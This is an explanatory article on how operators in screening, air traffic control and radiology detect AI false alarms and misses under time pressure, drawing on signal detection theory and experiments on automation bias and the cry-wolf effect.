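# How human operators catch AI false alarms and misses when time is short

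## What are AI false positives and false negatives, and what must the operator do about them?

Airports, hospitals, airlines, emergency services and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to watch for rare dangers such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour on an X-ray or another aircraft on a collision course. The system raises an alarm or gives a recommendation, and a person, the operator, has minutes or sometimes only seconds to decide whether to act on it. Every such system is sometimes wrong, and part of the operator's job is to notice when.

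An AI detector can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a target that is not there. A false negative, or miss, is silence or a "clear" message when the target is there. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists these errors with the two ways of being right, giving four possible outcomes for any yes-or-no diagnosis by a person or a machine. In cancer diagnosis, for example, a true positive is a verdict of "cancer" when cancer is present, and a true negative is a verdict of "no cancer" when it is absent.

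Sensitivity is the percentage of real targets that the AI flags, so every miss lowers it. Specificity is the percentage of harmless cases that the AI leaves unflagged, so every false alarm lowers it. Judging a system requires both figures, because a system that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless.

### Why no setting removes both errors

The standard account of these errors is signal detection theory. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then adopted it. Swets and colleagues illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye.

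In an example with made-up numbers, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40, and eyes with glaucoma have readings from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so someone has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is 30, every reading of 30 or more counts as glaucoma. Healthy eyes with readings of 30 or more are then false positives, and diseased eyes with readings below 30 are false negatives, or misses.

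The picture keeps apart two things that everyday talk of "accuracy" runs together. Discrimination is how far apart the humps stand, that is, how well the person or machine tells targets from non-targets at all. The threshold is the amount of evidence at which the person or machine says "target". The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the humps in units of their spread:

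d′ = z(share of targets flagged) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The formula assumes both humps are bell curves of equal width. A d′ of 0 means the humps coincide and the verdicts are no better than guesses.

Moving the threshold to the left catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, and moving it to the right does the reverse. In a breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, also with illustrative figures, a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist acts at 2% instead, those figures rise to 95 cancers found and 50 false alarms. By the formula, d′ is about 1.7 at the first threshold and 1.6 at the second, so the radiologist reads the images about as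 well as before and is only more willing to say "cancer".

Better evidence reduces the overlap between the scores of cases that warrant an alarm and those that don't, but even very good evidence tends to leave some. Scurich (2022) argues that however accurately an algorithm scores how dangerous people are, for instance for a no-fly list, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones. So when a supplier announces that an update has cut false alarms, the operator should first ask what happened to the misses, since the update may have improved discrimination or someone may have moved the threshold.

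Designers usually try to keep misses few, so most decision aids produce many false alarms, according to Wiczorek and Meyer in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. Whether that is the right choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### What an alarm is worth when targets are rare

How many false alarms count as "a lot" depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are real targets.

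If a scanner with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 100,000 items, of which 100 are real targets, it flags 90 of the targets. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless items, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The operator therefore receives 5,085 alarms, of which 90, or 1.8%, are real. This percentage is the positive predictive value. The scanner raises no alarm for the other 94,915 items, 10 of which are targets.

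The share of alarms that are right depends on how common targets are, so 95% specificity does not mean that 95% of alarms are right. If half of all items were targets, the same scanner would have a positive predictive value of 94.7%, meaning that 94.7% of its alarms would be right. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, even a warning system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen.

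This affects how to interpret the laboratory evidence. In an experiment that Wiczorek and Meyer ran with 72 students, between 60% and 80% of the aids' alarms were real, so the students had much more reason to believe an alarm than the scanner's operator has.

Overall accuracy doesn't help here. The scanner is right on 95% of items, but a broken scanner that never sounded an alarm would be right on 99.9%.

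Moving the scanner's threshold shows the trade-off in whole numbers. Its d′ is about 2.9, and on the assumption of equal bell curves the formula gives the results for a stricter and a more lenient setting of the same machine:

| Setting | Targets found (of 100) | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 43 | 57 | about 100 | 30% |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
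| Lenient | 99 | 1 | about 27,400 | 0.4% |

Changing from the middle row's setting to the last row's finds nine more targets but gives the operator about 22,400 more false alarms. The strict setting produces alarms that an operator could take seriously, but it misses more than half of the targets.

### Checking an alarm and finding a miss

The two errors leave the operator with very different work. An alarm points to something specific, such as a bag, a spot on an image or a pair of aircraft, so the operator has a definite question to answer and can often answer it quickly. When the AI misses something, the operator has to find it without knowing which of tens of thousands of items deserves a second look, or where on that item to look.

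Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the operator never errs. Checking the scanner's 5,085 alarms would take about 14 hours and find 90 targets, or one about every nine minutes. Checking the 94,915 items that raised no alarm would take about 264 hours and find ten, or one about every 26 hours. Nobody would staff that second job, and there would be little reason to own the scanner if people checked every item anyway.

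An explicit "clear" on each item helps a little because it gives the operator a moment to disagree, but it doesn't show where to look for a miss. It is also nearly always correct. For this scanner, the negative predictive value, which is the share of "clear" results that are right, is 99.99%. Operators who learn from experience to trust a "clear" therefore have good reason to do so.

Which errors an operator can catch therefore depends on how the job is arranged, and two different arrangements are both called human review. In one, a radiologist reads every image in full, with the AI's marks as an addition, and can find a tumour that the AI missed. In the other, an operator sees only what the AI has flagged, and so can reject false alarms but cannot catch misses.

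### The operator's own right and wrong answers

The operator therefore has a second detection problem in addition to the AI's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Miller, frames the two problems as the questions "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the second question as a separate signal detection task, in which the signals are the AI's faulty outputs.

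The operator, too, has four possible outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. If silence counts as advice to do nothing, they combine with the AI's four outcomes like this:

| What the AI does | The operator follows it | The operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, target present | Right advice followed: the operator stops the target | Right advice rejected: a flagged target gets through |
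| Alarm, no target | Wrong advice followed: **commission error** | Wrong advice rejected: the operator catches the false alarm |
| Silence, no target | Right advice followed: the item passes | Right advice rejected: a needless search |
| Silence, target present | Wrong advice followed: **omission error** | Wrong advice rejected: the operator catches the miss |

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as evacuating a terminal because of a hair dryer. An omission error is failing to act because the AI raised no alarm. Alarm researchers call the habits behind these errors compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. Newer work on AI advice uses "reliance" more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect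 advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, without distinguishing alarms from silences.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves, at the expense of other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when it should be accepted. Raees and Papangelis link over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior. They link algorithm aversion to people's confidence in their own judgment or a low opinion of the system's.

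A single error is poor evidence of either bias. If the scanner's operator glances at each flagged bag and waves it on, the operator will be right about 98 times in 100, even if the glance is worthless, and occasionally missing a weapon this way does not show an aversion to algorithms. To show a bias, one has to know how much weight the advice deserved, which depends on its predictive value and on what else the operator could see.

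For the same reason, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject is a misleading figure when it stands alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that range from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was wrong, the person kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. That looks like good error-catching. But when the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases, so they also turned down two thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Much of the 80% is simply reluctance to change one's mind. (Someone who rejected all advice unread would score 100%.)

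Berger and colleagues separate the two parts with the same measures used for the scanner. They count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, then calculate how well people tell right advice from wrong and how ready they are to accept advice in general. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of roughly 0.4, compared with 2.9 for the scanner in the example. The tasks are not comparable, so the gap should be given little weight, but a d′ of 0.4 means these people could barely tell the AI's good corrections from its bad ones.

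It is unclear how far such figures apply to control room operators who are short of time. To know whether someone caught an error or just happened to agree or disagree with the advice, a researcher needs to know what that person thought beforehand. So in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice, and then could revise. An operator with four seconds often has no time to form a first answer. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were also lay people, not professionals at the task.

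### What counts as time pressure

An operator is under time pressure when taking longer to decide makes some outcome worse. The simplest case is a fixed deadline, after which the decision is useless, as when a driver is still weighing a collision warning at the moment of impact. In other cases the pressure comes from a queue. If a baggage screener lingers over one bag, the belt backs up and other bags get less attention. In a third kind of case, the harm grows with delay. Treating a suspected stroke in an hour is worse than treating it now, but better than treating it in two. Real jobs combine these pressures. A radiologist on a night shift, for example, has a queue of scans to read, and a patient in that queue may be bleeding and getting worse with delay.

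The AI's errors affect how much time the operator has. When the operator works through a queue, false alarms make up 98% of what the scanner sends, and time spent on them is taken from the other 2%. When there is a deadline, the alert threshold also determines how early the warning comes. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for collision warnings. A system that alerts on weaker evidence gives the driver more time and distance to respond, but it also produces more unnecessary alerts, either because the sensor was mistaken or because a real hazard went away by itself. A stricter system avoids most of these unnecessary alerts but leaves the driver less time to check the alerts that remain.

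## How do frequent false alarms and frequent misses change what operators do?

An operator who works with the same system every day learns how it tends to err and adjusts to it. A baggage screener becomes slower to open flagged bags when the scanner keeps flagging hair dryers, and looks harder at the bags it passes after it has missed a knife. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer described the first adjustment as a change in compliance with alarms and the second as a change in reliance on silence.

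The distinction leads to the prediction that false alarms will lower only compliance, because they make alarms less believable, and that misses will lower only reliance, because they make silence less believable. Operators would be sensible to respond this way, since they can fully trust the silence of a system that never misses anything, however many false alarms it raises.

Researchers can easily measure compliance by whether and how fast people respond to alarms. Reliance is harder to measure because an operator who relies on silence does nothing visible, so researchers often add a second task. Operators who trust the silence can give the second task their full attention, while those who don't keep glancing back at the first and do worse on the second.

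### Testing the prediction

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for failures. The researchers made the gauge hard to read on purpose, so students had to do some arithmetic to tell whether it had left its safe range. For three of the four groups, a synthesised voice announced failures. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a real failure.

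One group of students had a perfect aid. A second group's aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and a third group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed aids were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Students' discrimination (d′) | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
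| None | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

The compliance half of the prediction held. Students whose aid often missed failures still responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid often raised false alarms took about four times as long, which was also longer than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they weren't ignoring the voice. They were probably checking the gauge before they answered, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of its misses, but it missed four failures in five, so they had to watch the gauge anyway.

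The prediction about reliance failed. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error in the seconds before any failure or alarm. It averaged 243 in this group, 182 in the group with the miss-prone aid, and less than 135 in each of the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the false-alarm group clearly steered worse than the group with the perfect aid. False alarms therefore damaged both behaviours, whereas misses damaged only reliance.

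Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happens because false alarms are so noticeable. An operator who looks at the gauge sees at once that an alarm was false, but may discover a miss late or never. After enough false alarms, people may distrust the whole aid without considering which of its messages are unreliable.

The design allows another explanation. In the false-alarm group, the voice alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect it almost every time, and glancing at the gauge beforehand was reasonable preparation. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because students who had already looked should have answered faster, and these students answered slowly. They also concede that so many interruptions could have disturbed the steering by themselves. A separate analysis of trials on which the aid was correctly silent gave the same result, but each student in this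 group had only eight such trials.

Other experiments don't all agree. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a flight-like tracking task while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with its alerts less but their tracking improved, which is roughly what Meyer's distinction predicts.

People seem to double-check an aid prone to false alarms more often when the stakes sound high. Wiczorek and Meyer let students give up two points for a second look at an image, when a right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. Students with an aid prone to false alarms often took a second look after both "target" and "no target" messages if the instructions described the task as cancer screening, but did so far less if the same task was described as sorting tissue into two types. Students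 also double-checked "no target" messages more often than "target" messages when the two were equally trustworthy. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people especially dislike being responsible for a miss, so it takes little to make them doubt a "no target" message.

Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested another possible cause, that people work better with an aid that shares their bias. For example, someone reluctant to say "target" might be irritated by an aid that says it often. Participants searched simulated baggage images, either alone or with an aid prone to misses or to false alarms. A points system encouraged each participant to say "target" readily, reluctantly or neither. Participants whose aid shared their bias did no better than those whose aid did not. Whatever their own bias, participants with the miss-prone aid reported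 targets faster than those with the false-alarm-prone aid. But neither the speed nor the accuracy results showed that false alarms did more harm overall than misses.

That last result contradicts Dixon and colleagues. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) concludes that the extra harm from false alarms may be less robust than earlier work suggested. One difference is that Bartlett's aid was right 95% of the time, while Dixon's flawed aids were right only 60% of the time. Perhaps people disregard an aid entirely only when it is wrong very often. The evidence is good that false alarms reduce compliance, but mixed on whether they also reduce reliance.

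### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, operators comply with alarms less, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Its strength depends mainly on the share of alarms that are real (the positive predictive value), but people don't adjust to that share completely. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, especially when the warning was part of the display they were judging.

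Airport screeners meet this problem daily. Software at many checkpoints draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive, and in some countries the screener then decides whether the alarm is right. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 professional screeners one of three simulated versions of such software. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss centre for security research, reports how often they accepted its alarms:

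| Version | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners' compliance depended on how often an alarm was right. The first and third versions differed greatly in sensitivity, but the same share of their alarms was real, and screeners accepted about the same share of alarms from each.

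A perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one, would accept exactly 30% of alarms when 30% were real, so the close match between the last two columns does not by itself show a cry-wolf effect. The harm lies in which alarms the screeners rejected. With the version like current machines, they rejected about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic lump. For these targets, screener and software together found fewer than the software would have found alone.

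Screeners rejected false alarms more often than true ones. They cleared most of the false alarms, so hardly more harmless bags went to a hand search with the version that flagged 20% of them than with the versions that flagged 5%. An airport that lets screeners overrule the software therefore gets shorter queues but misses some explosives that the software had found.

### Why air traffic controllers did not cry wolf

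In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns that two aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 real alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of the alerts false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. The laboratory results would have predicted less frequent or slower responses.

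The same radar tracks suggest a reason. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already following the traffic and had seen the conflict coming, so the alert served as a backup. A controller who is already following the traffic can check an alert almost at once, and may well know why a false one has gone off, for example because one of the aircraft is about to turn. The students in the gauge experiment had no such prior knowledge and had to work out every reading from scratch.

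Although 47% of the alerts were false, the 53% that were real is still a higher share than any of the three airport versions achieved. The comparison between facilities is also weak, because there were only five, and it would not reveal an effect that was equally strong at all of them. The study makes a large cry-wolf effect among these controllers unlikely, but it could have failed to detect a small one.

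Counts of ignored alerts alone can't show whether controllers ignore real ones. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* used data from en route centres, approach control and towers, and found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this partly on how often controllers responded. That is a fair way to estimate nuisance alerts, but using the result to judge whether controllers ignore real alerts would be circular, because an ignored real alert could be counted as a nuisance. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by using the aircraft's tracks to judge whether each alert was real.

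In some systems, a far larger share of alerts is false than in the ones Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in one West African airspace and classified 313 as false. Controllers there could ignore every alert and be right more than 99% of the time. Because only two alerts in eleven months were real, the controllers' record could hardly show whether they would still respond to the next real one.

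### When operators cannot see for themselves

If being able to see for themselves protects controllers, operators who can't easily see the target should have more trouble both when there is an alarm and when there isn't. Two later experiments with professional screeners, who had at most 15 seconds per image, fit this prediction.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices, where the casing conceals the wires and detonator. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were real. Some screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags, which is harder. This is how often they reported a target:

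| What the image contained | Device in a tray | Device in a packed bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| No target, alarm | 13% | 8% |
| No target, no alarm | 9% | 3% |

Screeners therefore ignored 42% of true alarms for bombs in trays and 54% for bombs in bags. When a bomb raised no alarm, they missed it 60% of the time in trays and 82% of the time in bags. The software alone would have found 75% of the bombs, but screeners working with it found only about half of those in trays and about 40% of those in bags.

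Huegli and colleagues attribute the bombs missed without an alarm to over-reliance on the software, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Screeners without the software, who saw the devices in trays, found fewer bombs than the aided group did. They must have missed around half or more, even though they had no software to rely on. For devices in bags, there was no unaided group to compare with. Each screener also saw only four bombs without an alarm, so the 60% and 82% are rather rough.

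The table suggests instead that the software influenced these screeners surprisingly little. About 1 in 4 images with an alarm contained a bomb, compared with about 1 in 85 images without an alarm. Yet for harmless images in trays, an alarm raised the rate of "target" answers only from 9% to 13%. The screeners seem to have judged most images by what they could see, and they could not see these bombs well. Their answers to a trust questionnaire didn't predict how closely they followed the software.

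In the second experiment, the bombs were easier to recognise. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 screeners who searched 534 images of ordinary bags. The software again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time 60% of its alarms were correct. Screeners found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, depending on the group, so they must have caught at least 60% of the bombs that raised no alarm. This rate was very different from the one in 2022, although the time limit was the same and the software's sensitivity was nearly the same. The difference probably arose because the bombs were easier to see, though the screeners were also a different sample and the alarms were more often right.

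This experiment mainly tested miscues, a third kind of error that Meyer's distinction doesn't cover. A miscue is an alarm in the wrong place, such as a red frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a knife somewhere else. A screener who rejects the alarm is right that the framed object isn't an explosive, but still has to find the knife. The wrong alarms all fell on harmless bags for one group of screeners, all fell on bags with a gun or a knife for another, and were split evenly between the two for a third.

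Screeners in both groups with miscues missed about 8 percentage points more knives. In the group whose wrong alarms were all miscues, half of the knife images had one. If the whole loss occurred on those images, a misplaced frame reduced detection by about 16 points. Detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, fell less. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stop searching once they have dealt with the alarm, although the groups took about equally long to answer.

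The third group did at least as badly as the second, even though it had half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues think this may be because a wrong alarm was harder for the third group to interpret. In the second group, a false frame always meant that a weapon was somewhere else in the bag, so screeners may have learned to keep looking. In the third group, as at a real checkpoint, a false frame could also mean that the bag was harmless.

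## How often do people catch a wrong AI recommendation?

Researchers usually measure how often operators catch an AI's errors by choosing in advance which cases the AI will get wrong. They then count how many people follow its wrong recommendations.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. The students watched gauges while doing other tasks, and some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and students could check its messages against the gauges, which were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Failing to respond in these cases was an omission error. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about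 65% of the time, a commission error, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The omission figure can be compared with that of the students who faced the same events without an aid. No such comparison exists for the commission figure, because people without an aid have no recommendation to follow. Several later studies also lack a comparison, and their results are easy to misread.

### What people would have done alone

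For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

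The inexperienced group's accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice. Neither accuracy figure is for radiologists working alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap came from wrong advice lowering accuracy and how much from right advice raising it. If the group would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without help, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, wrong advice lowered it by just 10.

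In the mammogram study, radiologists' experience made little difference when the AI's advice was right but helped a lot when it was wrong. Even the very experienced group chose the wrong category more often than the right one after bad advice. That group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

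A similar problem arises when researchers score individual answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count can include mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI. Measuring the harm from the advice requires the error rate on the same cases without it.

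### When the AI misses something

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured how often radiologists caught wrong AI recommendations. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each image was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI but actually by one of the researchers. The label was wrong for 12 images, with four patients who had cancer labelled "Normal" and eight who didn't labelled "Abnormal". Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had seen through the cover story.

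The AI mislabeled four cancers as "Normal". The radiologists had missed these cancers in 2.7% of readings without AI, but they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings with the false label, depending on the session. The 20.7% rate came from the session in which the AI drew a box around whatever it had flagged. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on flagged images, leaving them more for the unflagged ones. That session always came last, however, so practice may also have helped.

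Five radiologists read four images, so each percentage is based on only 20 readings. A rate of 33% means six or seven missed cancers, compared with at most one in the first session. The increase was statistically significant in all three sessions, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is still unclear.

Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which used computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious spots. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who didn't. The two groups were different people, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Still, two experiments with an unaided comparison show that when an AI marks nothing or labels a scan "normal", people overlook cancers they would otherwise have found.

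### When the AI raises a false alarm

The radiologists did worse on the eight healthy patients in the chest X-ray experiment. Without AI, they wanted a CT scan for 51.4% of them. With the false "Abnormal" label, that share rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%. They therefore rejected at most one false alarm in five, though even without AI they cleared only about half of these patients.

The rate was highest when the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and slightly lower when they believed the researchers would delete it. Bernstein and colleagues think agreeing with a recorded result feels safer in case of a lawsuit. If so, some of these "errors" came from radiologists who doubted the alarm but agreed with it to be safe.

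*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how radiologists respond to real false alarms from a commercial AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, which can burst and cause a stroke. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The radiologists rated each artery segment from 1 (aneurysm "certainly not present") to 4 ("certainly present").

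Inexperienced radiologists, who had spent a year or less in neuroradiology, gave a rating of 1 to the falsely flagged segments in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the AI and 21 times with it. Moderately experienced radiologists gave that rating of 1 in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Very experienced radiologists gave it in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

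Moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" is a small change, so these figures overstate how often the AI convinced anyone. The additional MRI scans are better evidence of harm. But the same inexperienced radiologists found all the aneurysms with the AI's help, compared with 69% without it, and teaching them to distrust the AI's marks could undo that gain. The researchers chose the scans for their true and false alarms, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have handled an aneurysm that the AI missed.

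People can also easily reject a false alarm when the evidence against it is clear. In a very small test in *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (2023), nurses looked for pregnant patients in insurance records. The test included a patient whom the model had wrongly identified as pregnant, and the nurse recognised the error. With so few cases, the result mainly shows that people don't accept every false alarm.

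### When studies mix the two errors

Some larger experiments don't report misses and false alarms separately, so they show how much wrong advice changes decisions but not which kind of error does more harm.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten intensive care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. They measured performance by how well these ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from those who weren't. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that the most accurate AI predictions improved performance by 53% to 67% compared with no AI, and the most misleading ones worsened it by 96% to 120%.

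A fall of more than 100% means that participants worried more about the patients who were safe than about the emergencies. For example, if participants without AI gave emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients 3, a fall of 100% would remove that four-point gap, and a fall of 120% would slightly reverse it. The study's figures are for the most misleading predictions, not typical wrong ones. Participants weren't short of information, because every case included vital signs and laboratory results. In the essay, the researchers add that the algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and that its misleading predictions caused nurses to get those cases wrong.

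Only one of these medical studies set a fixed time limit. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants classified each eardrum as normal or as having one of two kinds of ear disease. They then saw the same images in a new order, with made-up AI advice that was right for 18 and wrong for three. Accuracy fell from 41% to 25% on the three images with wrong advice and rose from 67% to 83% on the other 18.

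Everyone answered twice, so we can see who changed their mind. Participants who were right at first and then saw wrong advice gave up their correct answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). Some of them would have switched anyway, since people's answers vary from one viewing to the next. Even when the advice agreed with a correct first answer, 9% of participants switched to a wrong one. The effect of the wrong advice is therefore somewhat less than 54%, and perhaps much less, because the three images were harder than the rest and people were probably less sure of them.

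Incorrect advice appears to have misled even the most experienced doctors, although Hedman and colleagues write that it did not. Among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, accuracy on the three images fell from 56% without advice to 36% with incorrect advice. Medical students' accuracy fell by about as many points, from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors outperformed the students when given incorrect advice mostly because they were already more accurate without it.

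*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. The study used a real AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Its 94 participants were radiographers, who take such images, and radiography students. They gave their own answer first, then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its verdict. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. The drop was 9.6 percentage points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers.

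One reason may be that the participants had already committed to an answer. Another may be that they noticed how poor the AI was. Their average trust in it dropped by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, although each saw only three examinations. The comparison is also rough, because the first figure covers answers about single images and the second covers answers about whole examinations.

### Are misses or false alarms harder to catch?

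The table gives the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong. A dash means there is no figure. Kim's figures are the share of readings rated "certainly not present", and Dratsch's range runs from the least to the most experienced group.

| Study | Operators and task | AI's error | Time limit | Correct without advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students, simulated flight | Miss | Real-time task | 97% | 59% |
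| Skitka | Students, simulated flight | Wrong instruction | Real-time task | – | about 35% |
| Alberdi | Mammogram readers | Miss | – | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein | 5 radiologists, chest X-rays | Miss | None reported | 97% | 67–79% |
| Bernstein | 5 radiologists, chest X-rays | False alarm | None reported | 49% | 14–20% |
| Kim | 9 radiologists, brain scans | False alarm | None reported | 62% | 44% |
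| Dratsch | 27 radiologists, mammograms | Wrong category | None reported | – | 20–46% |
| Morey | 462 nursing students and nurses, intensive care cases | Both | None reported | – | 96–120% worse than without AI |
| Hedman | 259 doctors and students, eardrum images | Not separated | 30 seconds per image | 41% | 25% |
| Rainey | 94 radiographers and students, X-rays | Both | None reported | 62% | 58% |

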